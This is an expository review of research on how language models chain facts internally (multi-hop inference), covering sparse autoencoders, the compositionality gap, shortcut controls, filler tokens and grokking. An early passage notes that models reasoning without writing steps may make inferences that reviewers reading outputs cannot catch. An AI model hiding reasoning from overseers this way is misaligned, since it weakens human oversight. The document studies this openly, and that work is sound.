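# How language models represent multi-step relational inference

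## What multi-step relational inference is, and how a model could store it

Multi-step relational inference means chaining facts about how things are related. For example, Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, so the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. Similarly, the mother of a person's mother is that person's maternal grandmother. In both cases, the result of the first relation is the input to the second.

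A hop is one application of a relation to an entity, and the bridge entity is the one that links two hops. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) uses the notation g(f(x)) for a two-hop question, where x is the entity that the question names. The bridge entity is then f(x). If x is Dallas, f is "the state containing" and g is "the capital of", then f(x) is Texas and g(f(x)) is Austin. In the kinship example, f and g are both "the mother of", so f(x) is the mother and f(f(x)) is the grandmother.

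A language model can answer such a question without writing down the bridge entity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model directly answered "Austin". But a model may answer each hop correctly on its own and still get the whole question wrong. The share of questions for which this happens is called the compositionality gap.

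People who check a model by reading its output see only the steps it writes down. If a model can chain facts internally, it may make inferences that a reviewer would want to catch without writing them down.

A correct answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) distinguish a model that connects two stored facts from one that has also, redundantly, stored the composed fact. They point out that this difference has practical consequences. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston and an engineer edited that one fact in the model. The answer about Dallas would then change only if the model infers it from the two facts instead of recalling it ready-made.

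### From tokens to features

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its output one token at a time. For every token position it keeps a vector, a list of perhaps 4,000 numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector:

r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ)

Here r(ℓ) is the vector that enters layer ℓ and Δ(ℓ) is the layer's contribution. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Attention and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) both add to it. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and the MLP processes each position separately with a large collection of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model's activations are the numbers it computes during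 this pass, while its weights, or parameters, are set by training and stay the same from one question to the next.

If a model took the Dallas question one hop at a time, an MLP in an early layer might add information about Texas to the vector at the position of "Dallas". Attention would then carry that information to the end of the sentence, where the vector already encodes that the question asks for a capital. A later MLP would respond to Texas and "capital" together and add a vector that raises the score of "Austin".

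The layers run in a fixed order, which constrains where facts can be stored. If the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas is stored only in layers before the one where Texas first appears, the second hop cannot use it. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, conclude that a transformer may need two copies of the same facts, an early one for first hops and a late one for second hops. In the grandmother example, the model would have to learn "mother of" twice, even though it is a single relation.

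Researchers usually describe the "information about Texas" in a vector as a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines a linear representation as one in which each feature, meaning a property the model represents, has its own direction in the space of activations. An activation vector is then a weighted sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Researchers dispute how widely this holds. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes a weak version, on which some or many of the features that networks use have this form, from a strong one. Even the weak version makes it sensible to ask whether a given inference has a feature.

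A vector of 4,000 numbers has room for 4,000 perpendicular directions. Models can represent more features than that by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. This causes interference, because one active feature then looks like a faint activation of several others. Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in small networks, some of which had to compress 20 features into five dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, a network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparse, meaning that each was rarely active, the network began to give them overlapping directions, starting with the least important.

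Under superposition a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot find features by reading off neurons. The commonest tool for the job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, start from the decomposition

x ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) dᵢ

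in which x is the activation vector, b a constant offset, dᵢ a direction of length one, and aᵢ(x) the strength of entry i. An encoder computes the strengths:

aᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ

Wₑ is a matrix, bₑ a second offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder, whose columns are the directions dᵢ, adds the active entries back together into a reconstruction x̂. Training lowers a loss with two terms:

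loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ(x)|

The squared error penalises poor reconstruction. The other term, an L1 penalty whose weight λ the researcher chooses, penalises activity, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each vector from few dictionary entries. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a small transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries.

Each entry of such a dictionary is a latent. Many papers also call it a feature, but a latent is part of the SAE and may not match a feature of the model. The loss has no term that measures this mismatch, and it can even favour a latent for a frequent combination of features, an effect that *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* examines on artificial data. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, which lets researchers link latents into a causal graph. Lindsey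 and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million latents for their work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### A feature of its own, or a combination of shared ones

The central hypothesis is that inferences that occur often in the training text get dedicated features, each of which represents one composed inference or composed relation. Under this hypothesis, new combinations stay distributed across many features that jointly carry the information, and no single feature represents the inference by itself.

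*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates this contrast, which predates language models, with an example about coloured shapes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. One network might have a neuron for each pair of colour and shape, so that "red circle" and "red square" are separate units with nothing in common. Another might have separate neurons for colours and shapes, and represent a red circle by activating "red" and "circle" together. The second scheme needs fewer units and can represent combinations it was not trained on. But the first lets a later layer pick out black circles and white triangles while ignoring white circles and black triangles, which a weighted sum over separate colours and shapes cannot do.

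Olah distinguishes two meanings of "distributed" that are often confused. A representation can be distributed because its content divides into parts that combine, such as colour and shape, or because its direction runs across many neurons in superposition. Only the first is evidence against a dedicated feature. A feature for "Dallas to Austin" could involve a thousand neurons and still be dedicated, as long as it is one direction with one meaning.

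He also warns about probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. In the network with one neuron per coloured shape, a probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the neurons for red shapes, although the network has no feature for red. Similarly, if a model had separate features for Dallas to Austin, Houston to Austin and so on for every other Texan city, a probe for "Texas" might work well even though nothing in the activations represented Texas.

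A researcher could test the hypothesis by comparing two compositions whose separate hops are equally common in the training text, where one composition is stated often and the other never. If the hypothesis is right, the model should have a feature that responds to the frequent composition but not to either hop alone. Deleting this feature should make the model get the composed question wrong while it still correctly answers "Which state contains Dallas?" and "What is the capital of Texas?" For the new composition, deleting any one feature should also affect other questions, because they use the same features. The hops must be matched because Dallas, Texas and Austin are all common words, and a feature found for this composition might exist only because the cities are famous.

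A model may also never compute a new combination, and so have no representation of it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models fail on two-hop questions when the second hop lies outside the training distribution, even though they have learned both facts. A wrong answer to an unfamiliar question is therefore not evidence of distributed storage.

### Fact, relation or answer

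Suppose a single feature becomes active whenever a model completes the Dallas sentence. It could represent the composed fact that links Dallas to Austin. If so, it would respond to Dallas together with a request for its state's capital. It would not respond to the same request about Houston, although the answer is also Austin, or to "the capital of Texas", which reaches Austin in one hop.

A feature could instead stand for a composed relation, whatever the entity. For example, a "grandmother" feature would become active for anybody's grandmother. Kinship is a promising place to look for such a feature because English has a word for this composition, unlike "capital of the state containing", and text that uses the word treats it as a single relation. A model might well have a feature for grandmothers in general but none for any particular person's grandmother. This would support the hypothesis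 about relations but would be little evidence about facts.

The feature could also represent only the answer. Lindsey and colleagues label one group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku "say Austin" because these features promote that word as the next output, and they distinguish this group from the one for Texas. An answer feature is easy to mistake for a stored inference because it is active whenever the model answers the Dallas question correctly. But it would be just as active before "Austin" in a sentence that requires no inference.

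Some evidence suggests that models represent entities and relations as separate parts. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* identifies groups of SAE latents that are active together, some for countries and others for relations a country can have. Removing a group changed the model's output in predictable ways, and amplifying a country group together with a relation group produced answers that combined the two. These tasks join an entity to a relation, so they don't show whether two relations in a row, such as "mother of" twice, remain separate or fuse into one.

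### The route and the storage

How a model gets from Dallas to Austin is a separate question from whether a single feature represents the composition. On the step-by-step route, the model first computes the bridge entity, Texas, and then uses it to compute the answer. On the direct route, it goes from the first entity to the answer without representing the bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick find signs of both routes in the same models. When a model from the Llama 3 family had to give the Spanish word for an antonym, the English antonym could be read from its intermediate activations before the Spanish word appeared. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director could not be read from the activations at any point.

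The table crosses the two questions. Its cells hold possible mechanisms, which are illustrations and not findings.

| | A dedicated feature for the composition | Distributed over many features |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | One feature responds to Dallas plus "capital of the state containing" and promotes "Austin"; nothing represents Texas | Features for a film's decade, country and genre each favour certain birth years; nothing represents the director |
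| Step-by-step route | One "grandmother" feature sets off two lookups of "mother of", and the mother appears in between | A feature for Texas and a feature for "capital" jointly promote "Austin"; neither stands for the step from Dallas to Austin |

The film example shows why a direct route need not use a dedicated feature. Martin Scorsese, who directed a version of *Cape Fear*, was born in 1942. A model could get near that year by combining many weak cues about the film, without ever representing Scorsese. Khandelwal and Pavlick offer a different mechanism. They find that models tend to take the direct route on tasks where adding the same vector to the representation of any x leads to that of g(f(x)). No individual film then needs its own feature, but the shared vector might itself be a feature for the composed relation, "birth year of the director of". They fitted this vector from outside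 the model by regression, and a good fit does not establish that the model holds it as a unit.

The step-by-step route may well use a single feature for the bridge entity. In the lower right cell, Texas has one, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas in the steps leading to the answer "Austin". The model also uses such a feature for questions about Houston, the governor of Texas and anything else Texan, so finding it is evidence for the step-by-step route but not for dedicated storage of the composition.

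A model can also use both routes at once. Yang and colleagues expect a model to draw on several pathways for one prediction, from shallow word association to real multi-hop reasoning, and Lindsey and colleagues report that in the Dallas case a two-step path coexists with a shortcut. The term "direct" is also imprecise. Khandelwal and Pavlick define it by the absence of a readily detectable bridge entity, so a computation that uses a bridge entity in a form their readout misses would count as direct.

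### What it would cost to store everything

The argument for linking dedicated features to frequency starts from how quickly the number of possible questions grows with each hop. If there are 10,000 entities and 50 relations, and every relation applies to every entity, there are 10,000 × 50 = 500,000 one-hop facts. A two-hop question picks an entity and two relations, so there are 10,000 × 50 × 50 = 25 million two-hop questions. There are 1.25 billion three-hop questions.

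Johnston and colleagues convert such counts into bits. If each answer is one of N entities, specifying it takes log₂N bits, or about 13.3 for 10,000 entities. With R relations, a model needs N·R·log₂N bits to store every one-hop fact once, and N·R²·log₂N bits to memorise every two-hop answer independently, which is R times as many (50 times here). As explained above, a transformer that composes facts has to store them twice, but this still takes far fewer bits than memorising the two-hop answers.

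Bits convert roughly into model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a capacity of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, with estimates running up to about 3.6, while Johnston and colleagues measured about 1.6 in their own one-hop experiments. At 2 bits the example comes out like this:

| What the model stores | Items | Bits | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each one-hop fact once | 500,000 | 6.6 million | 3.3 million |
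| Each one-hop fact twice | 1 million | 13.3 million | 6.6 million |
| Every two-hop answer | 25 million | 332 million | 166 million |
| The commonest 1% of two-hop answers | 250,000 | 3.3 million | 1.7 million |

Storing every composition takes 25 times as much storage as holding the facts twice and composing them. Storing the most common 1% of compositions as well adds only 25% to the storage needed for composing. A model that did both would retrieve familiar cases quickly and use a general method for the rest, as the hypothesis describes.

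166 million parameters is a small fraction of the many billions in a large model, so the argument depends on scale. With 10 million entities and 500 relations, two copies of the one-hop facts would take about 116 billion parameters at the same rate, and the full set of two-hop answers would take about 29 trillion. Both figures are too high for real facts, because most relations apply to only a few kinds of entity. A city, for example, has no mother. Real answers also repeat (every city in Texas has Austin as its state capital), which makes them easier to compress than the random facts that the formulas assume.

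Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, use a similar comparison to explain the behaviour of small transformers they trained on invented facts. A memorising circuit stores the one-hop facts and, separately, every composed fact in the training set. A generalising circuit stores the one-hop facts in its lower layers and a second copy of those used as second hops in its upper layers. In one setting, the training set had 7.2 composed facts per one-hop fact, so the memorising circuit would store 8.2 facts for each one-hop fact, while the generalising circuit would store at most 2. Wang and colleagues argue that training eventually favours the circuit that stores fewer facts, helped by weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

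Their comparison also exposes a gap in the counting argument, which shows that a model has room to store common compositions but not that it will store them. Storing the link from Dallas to Austin as a single fact takes one entry. Placing a second copy of "the capital of Texas is Austin" in a later layer also takes one entry, and that copy works for Houston too, so the dedicated entry never saves storage. Something else would have to favour it, perhaps that a common question weighs more in training, or that a model learns to memorise before it learns to compose, as the transformers of Wang and colleagues did. Even if a model does store the composed fact in its weights, the fact may not appear as a feature in the activations, because the model could store it as a small adjustment across many weights, with no direction that represents it.

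### Whether limited capacity forces sharing

An argument from 2026 starts from the activations and arrives at shared features by another road. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, consider the final matrix of a transformer, which holds one vector wₜ for every token t in the vocabulary. The score of a token is the product of wₜ with the last residual-stream vector. They claim that under limited capacity the best arrangement builds each token's vector from a common stock of feature directions:

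wₜ = Σₖ αₜₖ dₖ

The dₖ are the shared directions, which are far fewer than the tokens, and αₜₖ is the amount of feature k in token t. For example, "Austin" might consist of some "Texas", some "capital" and some "city".

The proof assumes that the readout is linear, each context activates only a few features, many tokens have attributes in common, and the vocabulary is much larger than the width of the vectors. With typical values of 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, at most 4,000 tokens can have mutually perpendicular vectors, so the others must share directions. Sharing a direction causes problems only when both tokens are plausible in the same context, because the model then cannot adjust their scores independently along that direction. If this is rare, using a few shared features is more efficient overall than giving every token a separate direction.

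The proposition concerns the vectors of output tokens, so it extends to inference only by analogy. The analogous argument would be that a model must build 25 million compositions from parts, because they cannot each have a direction among 4,000 dimensions. But whether "Austin" divides into Texas and capital has no bearing on whether the step from Dallas to Austin has a feature.

The dimensional step is also weaker in the middle of the model than at its output. It rules out one direction per item by counting perpendicular directions, but under superposition the directions need not be exactly perpendicular. Olah observes that m units can hold a number of items that grows exponentially with m, provided that the items do not combine with each other and that a non-linear step retrieves them. The output layer that Saurez and colleagues describe is linear, but the MLPs in earlier layers are not,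 and a composed fact would most plausibly be stored there. The model may therefore have room for millions of dedicated features, though they would interfere with each other.

Frequency is central to the hypothesis, but the proof considers only how often two tokens compete. It doesn't use how often a single token occurs, so it favours sharing for all items and gives no reason to exempt common ones. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues are closer to the hypothesis, since their most important features were the last to lose a dimension of their own. Frequent inferences might behave the same way if they count as important. But the researchers supplied the list of features in advance, so the experiments didn't test whether a frequent combination would become a feature.

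Literature searches found no study that measures how often a composed inference occurs in training data and then checks whether the model has a feature for it. The closest work is on single hops. *LMEnt* (2025) counts how many training passages mention both a fact's subject and its answer, and tracks which facts a model learns and forgets during training. The model recalled frequent facts better, but frequency alone did not explain which facts it learned and forgot. When a fact first appeared in training and how the text mentioned the entities may also have mattered. A study of composed inferences would have to control for both, and for the frequency of each hop.

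## What answers alone reveal about composing and memorising

The easiest way to study multi-step inference is to ask a model questions and score its answers. This needs no access to activations, so it also works for proprietary models. But a model can reach a right answer in several ways, only one of which is an internal inference.

### Forcing an immediate answer

When a model writes "Texas" before "Austin", "Texas" becomes part of the text it reads next, and the second hop can start again from the first layer. A test of internal inference has to prevent this. Researchers ask about each hop separately to confirm that the model knows both facts, then ask the composed question and accept only a bare answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick show the model ten solved examples that go straight from input to output, and accept a response only if it matches the expected answer exactly.

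Many current models reason in a separate channel before they answer, and turning this channel off doesn't always stop them from reasoning in the answer itself. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026), Pashby disabled the channel, but about 40% of the answers from two of the models still ran to several lines. Pashby then retested those two with a limit of 16 tokens per answer and scored the whole response instead of its last line.

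### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022. They tested the GPT-3 family with questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. If H is the number of questions for which a model answers both hops correctly, and C is the number of those for which it also answers the composed question correctly, then

gap = 1 − C/H

If a model answers both hops correctly for 200 questions but gets only 122 of the composed questions right, its gap is 39%. Questions where it gets either hop wrong don't count, so missing facts don't widen the gap.

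Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, with 100 examples of each: finding the Spanish word for an antonym, the capital of the country where a park lies, the birth year of a book's author, and the result of adding 100 to a number and then doubling the sum. The gap fell from 72% in the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% in the one with 405 billion, and from 74% in the 1-billion OLMo 2 model to 49% in the 32-billion one. Each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the instruction-tuned 405-billion Llama model did no better than the 70-billion one. Written reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it. With a budget of 2,000 reasoning tokens, OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o from the same generation, and DeepSeek-R1 had 31%, against 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

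For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across a wider set of 18 tasks. How often the model could solve both hops of a task did not correlate with how often it solved the composition, so learning more facts would not obviously make such a model better at combining them.

The gap measures only failures. A model with a gap of 39% gets the other 61% of composed questions right, but it may have memorised any of those answers instead of composing them.

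### Ways to be right without composing

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, discuss the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model could answer correctly without using the year. Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" often appear together in text, and that association may be enough. The model might also ignore Johansson and name a country that is often the answer to such questions.

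A question's wording can also provide a shortcut. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, gives the example of asking for the birthday of the 17th US president. Writers introduce Andrew Johnson with that phrase so often that it works as another name for him. The question therefore needs only one hop, from the man to his birthday, although it appears to need two.

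Anyone who wants to measure composition has to remove such cases, but the hypothesis about frequent inferences concerns some of them. If many documents mention an entity together with the answer, they may state the composed fact, and the model could have learned it directly from them. Similarly, "17th US president" is a frequent combination that a model may no longer have to put together. A test that excludes familiar cases shows how well models handle new combinations. To learn about the familiar ones, a researcher has to test them as well and compare the results.

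### Removing pairs that occur together

Yang and colleagues could not search the training data of most models, so they searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora. They began with about 100,000 questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and dropped every question whose first entity and answer appeared in the same document under any of their listed names. They also avoided first entities whose names give away the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" gives away the United States. This left 7,232 questions.

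To catch guesses, they asked each question again without the identifying detail, for example "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the person was born?" If a model answered both versions correctly, they excluded the question for that model. They also excluded answers in which the model wrote down the bridge entity or listed several candidates. Because the check for guesses removes only correct answers, it may discard some that the model did infer and make the scores slightly too low.

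On the remaining questions, they measured the share of composed questions a model gets right when it knows both hops, which is one minus the gap. Of the 41 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 8.4%, followed by GPT-4o at 7.6%. GPT-4o reached 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning.

Accuracy varied greatly with the type of bridge entity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 82.6% of questions right when the bridge entity was a country but 6.7% when it was a year, and GPT-4o got 84.5% and 5.7%. The overall scores are low because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country. The filter caused this imbalance, since for some kinds of question the first entity and the answer nearly always appear in the same documents.

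Yang and colleagues speculate that facts about countries may appear together, or already composed, more often in training data, which would fit the hypothesis that familiarity matters. The second hops also differ. The country questions mostly ask for national anthems and numeric country codes, while the year questions ask for Nobel laureates and Winter Olympics host cities. Some second hops may be harder to perform internally than others, whatever the bridge entity.

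In the same study, the researchers built another dataset with almost the same mix of relations but without the controls, and models scored about three times as high on it. The difference includes lucky guesses as well as pairs that occur together, so it doesn't measure how many compositions models have memorised. But it does show that a test without such controls can greatly overstate how much a model composes. The earlier questions from Press and colleagues had this problem. The first entity and the answer appear together in Dolma, a public training corpus, for 85% of those questions and for all of the ones about the capital of a celebrity's country. If these shortcuts helped the GPT-3 models, Press and colleagues underestimated the gap.

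For one small model, OLMo 7B, the researchers had the complete training data, so they could rule out co-occurrence instead of estimating it. They followed the model through 557 saved stages of its training and found 110 questions for which it answered both single hops correctly at some point, probably without guessing. It answered 13 of the composed questions correctly at some stage, and in 12 of these cases it learned the single hops first. In one case, it correctly named the Philippine national anthem when asked for the anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located, although no training sequence contained both the university and the anthem. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce composition, though it rarely did so in a model of this size.

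### Questions that nobody writes down

Rather than search a corpus, Greenblatt made the connection between the hops so arbitrary that a document stating the composed fact is unlikely to exist. Each question starts with a fact whose value is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death. It then uses that number to identify something unrelated: the element with that atomic number, the US state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium, which is 43, so the question is about the 1943 prize. Longer questions add further hops, such as the winner's year of birth or the state's motto.

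He chose templates with many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and he left out phrases that work as names. As a check, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 about each hop separately, and it got 99.7% right. It got 96.8% of the composed questions right when it wrote out its reasoning. So when that model fails without written reasoning, missing facts are rarely the cause.

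The strongest model he tested was Gemini 3 Pro. The table compares its scores with those of Claude Opus 4, both with and without filler tokens. These are tokens without relevant content that the researcher adds after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
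| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The much older GPT-4 reached 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three, and no model did clearly better than chance on four. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, appears to answer some four- and five-hop questions without written reasoning, though not reliably when a hop needs an obscure fact.

Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its answer for it and counted a response as wrong if any reasoning came back. However, the service that relayed the answers might sometimes have withheld the reasoning. He put the probability that this seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%, partly because Gemini did no better than chance on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have helped it answer.

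Filler tokens carry no information about the question, but each one gives the model another position at which its layers can process the question, and later positions can read the results through attention. Older models gained nothing from them. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published Greenblatt's results, dates the change to models released since 2024. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that filler also helped two open models. On questions such as the last letter of an Indian state's capital, adding dots or numbers after the question raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, since a transformer of this kind processes text from left to right and cannot work on a question it has not yet reached.

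If an answer improves with extra processing, the model probably had not memorised the whole inference. But this is weak evidence, because filler also helps with tasks that require recalling only one fact. In tests by Brauer and colleagues, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on a task that required adding a given number to one recalled number.

Another set of questions separates the effect of needing more facts from the effect of needing more steps that depend on each other. Greenblatt asked models for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. A model can look up both numbers at once, since neither depends on the other. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. He then asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which adds a lookup that cannot begin until the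 sum is available. Claude's score fell to 7.3% and Gemini's to 36.0%. None of the numbers added in the second set were atomic numbers, so the two sets are not perfectly matched, but the size of the drop suggests that the main obstacle is having steps that depend on earlier ones.

He also tried a version with better-known facts. Claude Opus 4 improved from 31% to 52% on two-hop questions, but Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. He tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, and the easier version had no questions about awards. The change of topic makes Claude's improvement hard to interpret too. Although the separate facts were better known, the link between an atomic number and a US state is no more common in text than before.

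### Recalled facts and facts in the prompt

A researcher can also put the facts into the prompt, so that the model has to combine them but doesn't have to remember them. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared recalling facts with reading them, using chains of up to six Wikidata facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. For the memory test, they kept only chains in which the model knew every fact. For the reading test, they stated the facts in the prompt but gave every entity an invented name, so that the model couldn't rely on memory. They also mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations, so the model had to follow the right chain from its start.

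The three main models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, answered every two-hop question correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but between 37% and 64% correctly from memory. At three hops, they still scored at least 94% with the facts in the prompt. At four hops, they scored at most 12% from memory, while Kimi still scored 81% with the facts in the prompt.

The scores from memory may overstate how well models compose facts. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that are not neighbours in the chain, but they did not search training text for entities that occur together. A document about *Jaws* may well mention when its director was born, so a model could learn to link the film to that date without composing two facts.

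The order of a transformer's layers may explain why models do better with facts in the prompt. A stored fact may sit in layers too early for the second hop, whereas a fact in the prompt is in the activations, where attention in many layers can reach it. The experiment did not test this explanation. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found a related pattern when they taught facts to models. The models could combine two of these facts without written reasoning if the facts appeared together in training or in the prompt.

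But having the facts in the prompt is not always enough. Detkov and colleagues also gave models random networks of 50 to 60 nodes, written as a list of connected pairs. The three models could name a neighbour of a given node 99% to 100% of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. In the Wikidata chains, each hop has its own relation, so words such as "director" and "birth year" indicate which fact to use next. The pairs in a network have no such labels, and the model also has to check that the node isn't a direct neighbour.

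Smaller models struggle even with labelled facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. One test gave them three people's birth years, stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts. The perfect two-hop scores in *ImplicitHop* come from far larger models, so the ability to combine facts from a prompt seems to develop late.

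### Familiar and invented words for the same relations

Pashby kept the facts in the prompt and varied only their wording. Each of 500 family puzzles came in two versions. One states in English that Julia and Ben are siblings and that Ben is a parent of Eric, then asks how Julia is related to Eric. The other defines "wug" as the relation between siblings and "nuk" as the relation of a parent to a child, and states the same facts using those words. The correct answer to both is "aunt".

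| Model | Familiar words | Invented words | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 35.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 26.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 5.4 |

All four models did better with familiar words. Qwen3.8-27B showed the largest difference, partly because it often answered with a word, such as "sister", that was not on the list of accepted relations. For Qwen3.8-Max, nearly all of the difference came from great-aunts and great-uncles. Without these, it shrank to 1.4 points, which could be chance.

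Familiar wording would probably help a model that had a dedicated feature for "aunt" that responded directly to "sibling" and "parent". But a model without one would also do worse on the invented version, because it needs extra steps to look up what "wug" and "nuk" mean before it can compose the relations. The invented versions were also longer, and the facts could appear in a different order.

A follow-up experiment suggests that producing the answer was also part of the problem. On a harder set of puzzles, the difference for Gemma 4 31B was 35.6 points. It fell to 4.0 points when the prompt listed the 15 possible English answers, and to 0.4 when the model could answer with a letter that stood for the relation. With the list, Qwen3.8-27B reversed the difference and scored 9.8 points higher on invented words. The family relations had not changed, so if a missing "aunt" feature had caused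 the failures with invented words, listing the answers should not have removed most of them, unless the list itself activated the feature.

### Different kinds of familiarity

Familiarity affects what models get right, but the experiments vary different kinds of familiarity. Yang and colleagues controlled whether the first entity and the answer occur in the same documents, Greenblatt changed how well known the separate facts are, and Pashby changed the words for the relations. None of them compared frequent and unstated compositions with equally familiar hops, which is the comparison needed to test the hypothesis.

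Even that comparison would not show how the model stores the inference. Suppose a model can name the capital of the state containing Dallas but fails for a small Texan town, although it knows that the town is in Texas. Two mechanisms could produce these answers. The model may have stored the link from Dallas to Austin as a unit. Or it may use the same two steps for both places, with the town's link to Texas strong enough to answer a direct question but formed too late in the layers to start the second step.

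## Models trained on controlled facts

To tell whether a model composed an answer or recalled it, researchers have to know what was in its training data. Even when the corpus is public, searching it for names that occur together can miss paraphrases. Some researchers therefore train models on invented facts. They control which composed facts appear in the training text and how often, so a model that reliably answers questions about composed facts left out of the text cannot have memorised the answers.

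### What the training text leaves out

Suppose that in an invented world Jennifer's instructor is Robert and Robert's teacher is Frank. The training text states both facts. For some people it also states the composed fact, in this case that the teacher of Jennifer's instructor is Frank, without naming Robert. The test then uses three groups of composed questions:

| Test question | What the model saw in training | What a correct answer suggests |
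|---|---|---|
| Stated composition | The composed answer itself | Recall or composition |
| New combination | Both facts, each as part of other composed facts but never together | Composition |
| Isolated facts | Both facts, but only on their own | Composition that works for any fact the model knows |

Many papers call the new combinations "in-distribution" and the isolated facts "out-of-distribution". The isolated facts are the harder test, and they resemble the case where a user teaches a model one new fact and expects it to draw conclusions.

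### Composition that arrives late

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each, keeping 5% of the facts isolated. In their main run, the model reproduced over 99% of the training set after about 14,000 steps, but until then it had never got more than 9.2% of new combinations right. When they trained it for about 50 times as long, accuracy on new combinations rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Accuracy on isolated facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

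The length of the delay depended on the ratio of composed facts to single facts, not the amount of data. When that ratio was 18 instead of 7.2, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training set, although the training text then contained roughly 95% of all possible compositions. Adding entities at a fixed ratio did not change the delay.

Wang and colleagues used patching to see what changed inside the model. They replaced one activation with its counterpart from a slightly different question and checked whether the output changed. Before the late improvement, they could already read the bridge entity from the middle layers, but replacing that activation hardly affected the answer. Its effect on the answer grew strong only during the long second phase. So a model can represent the bridge entity for a question without using it.

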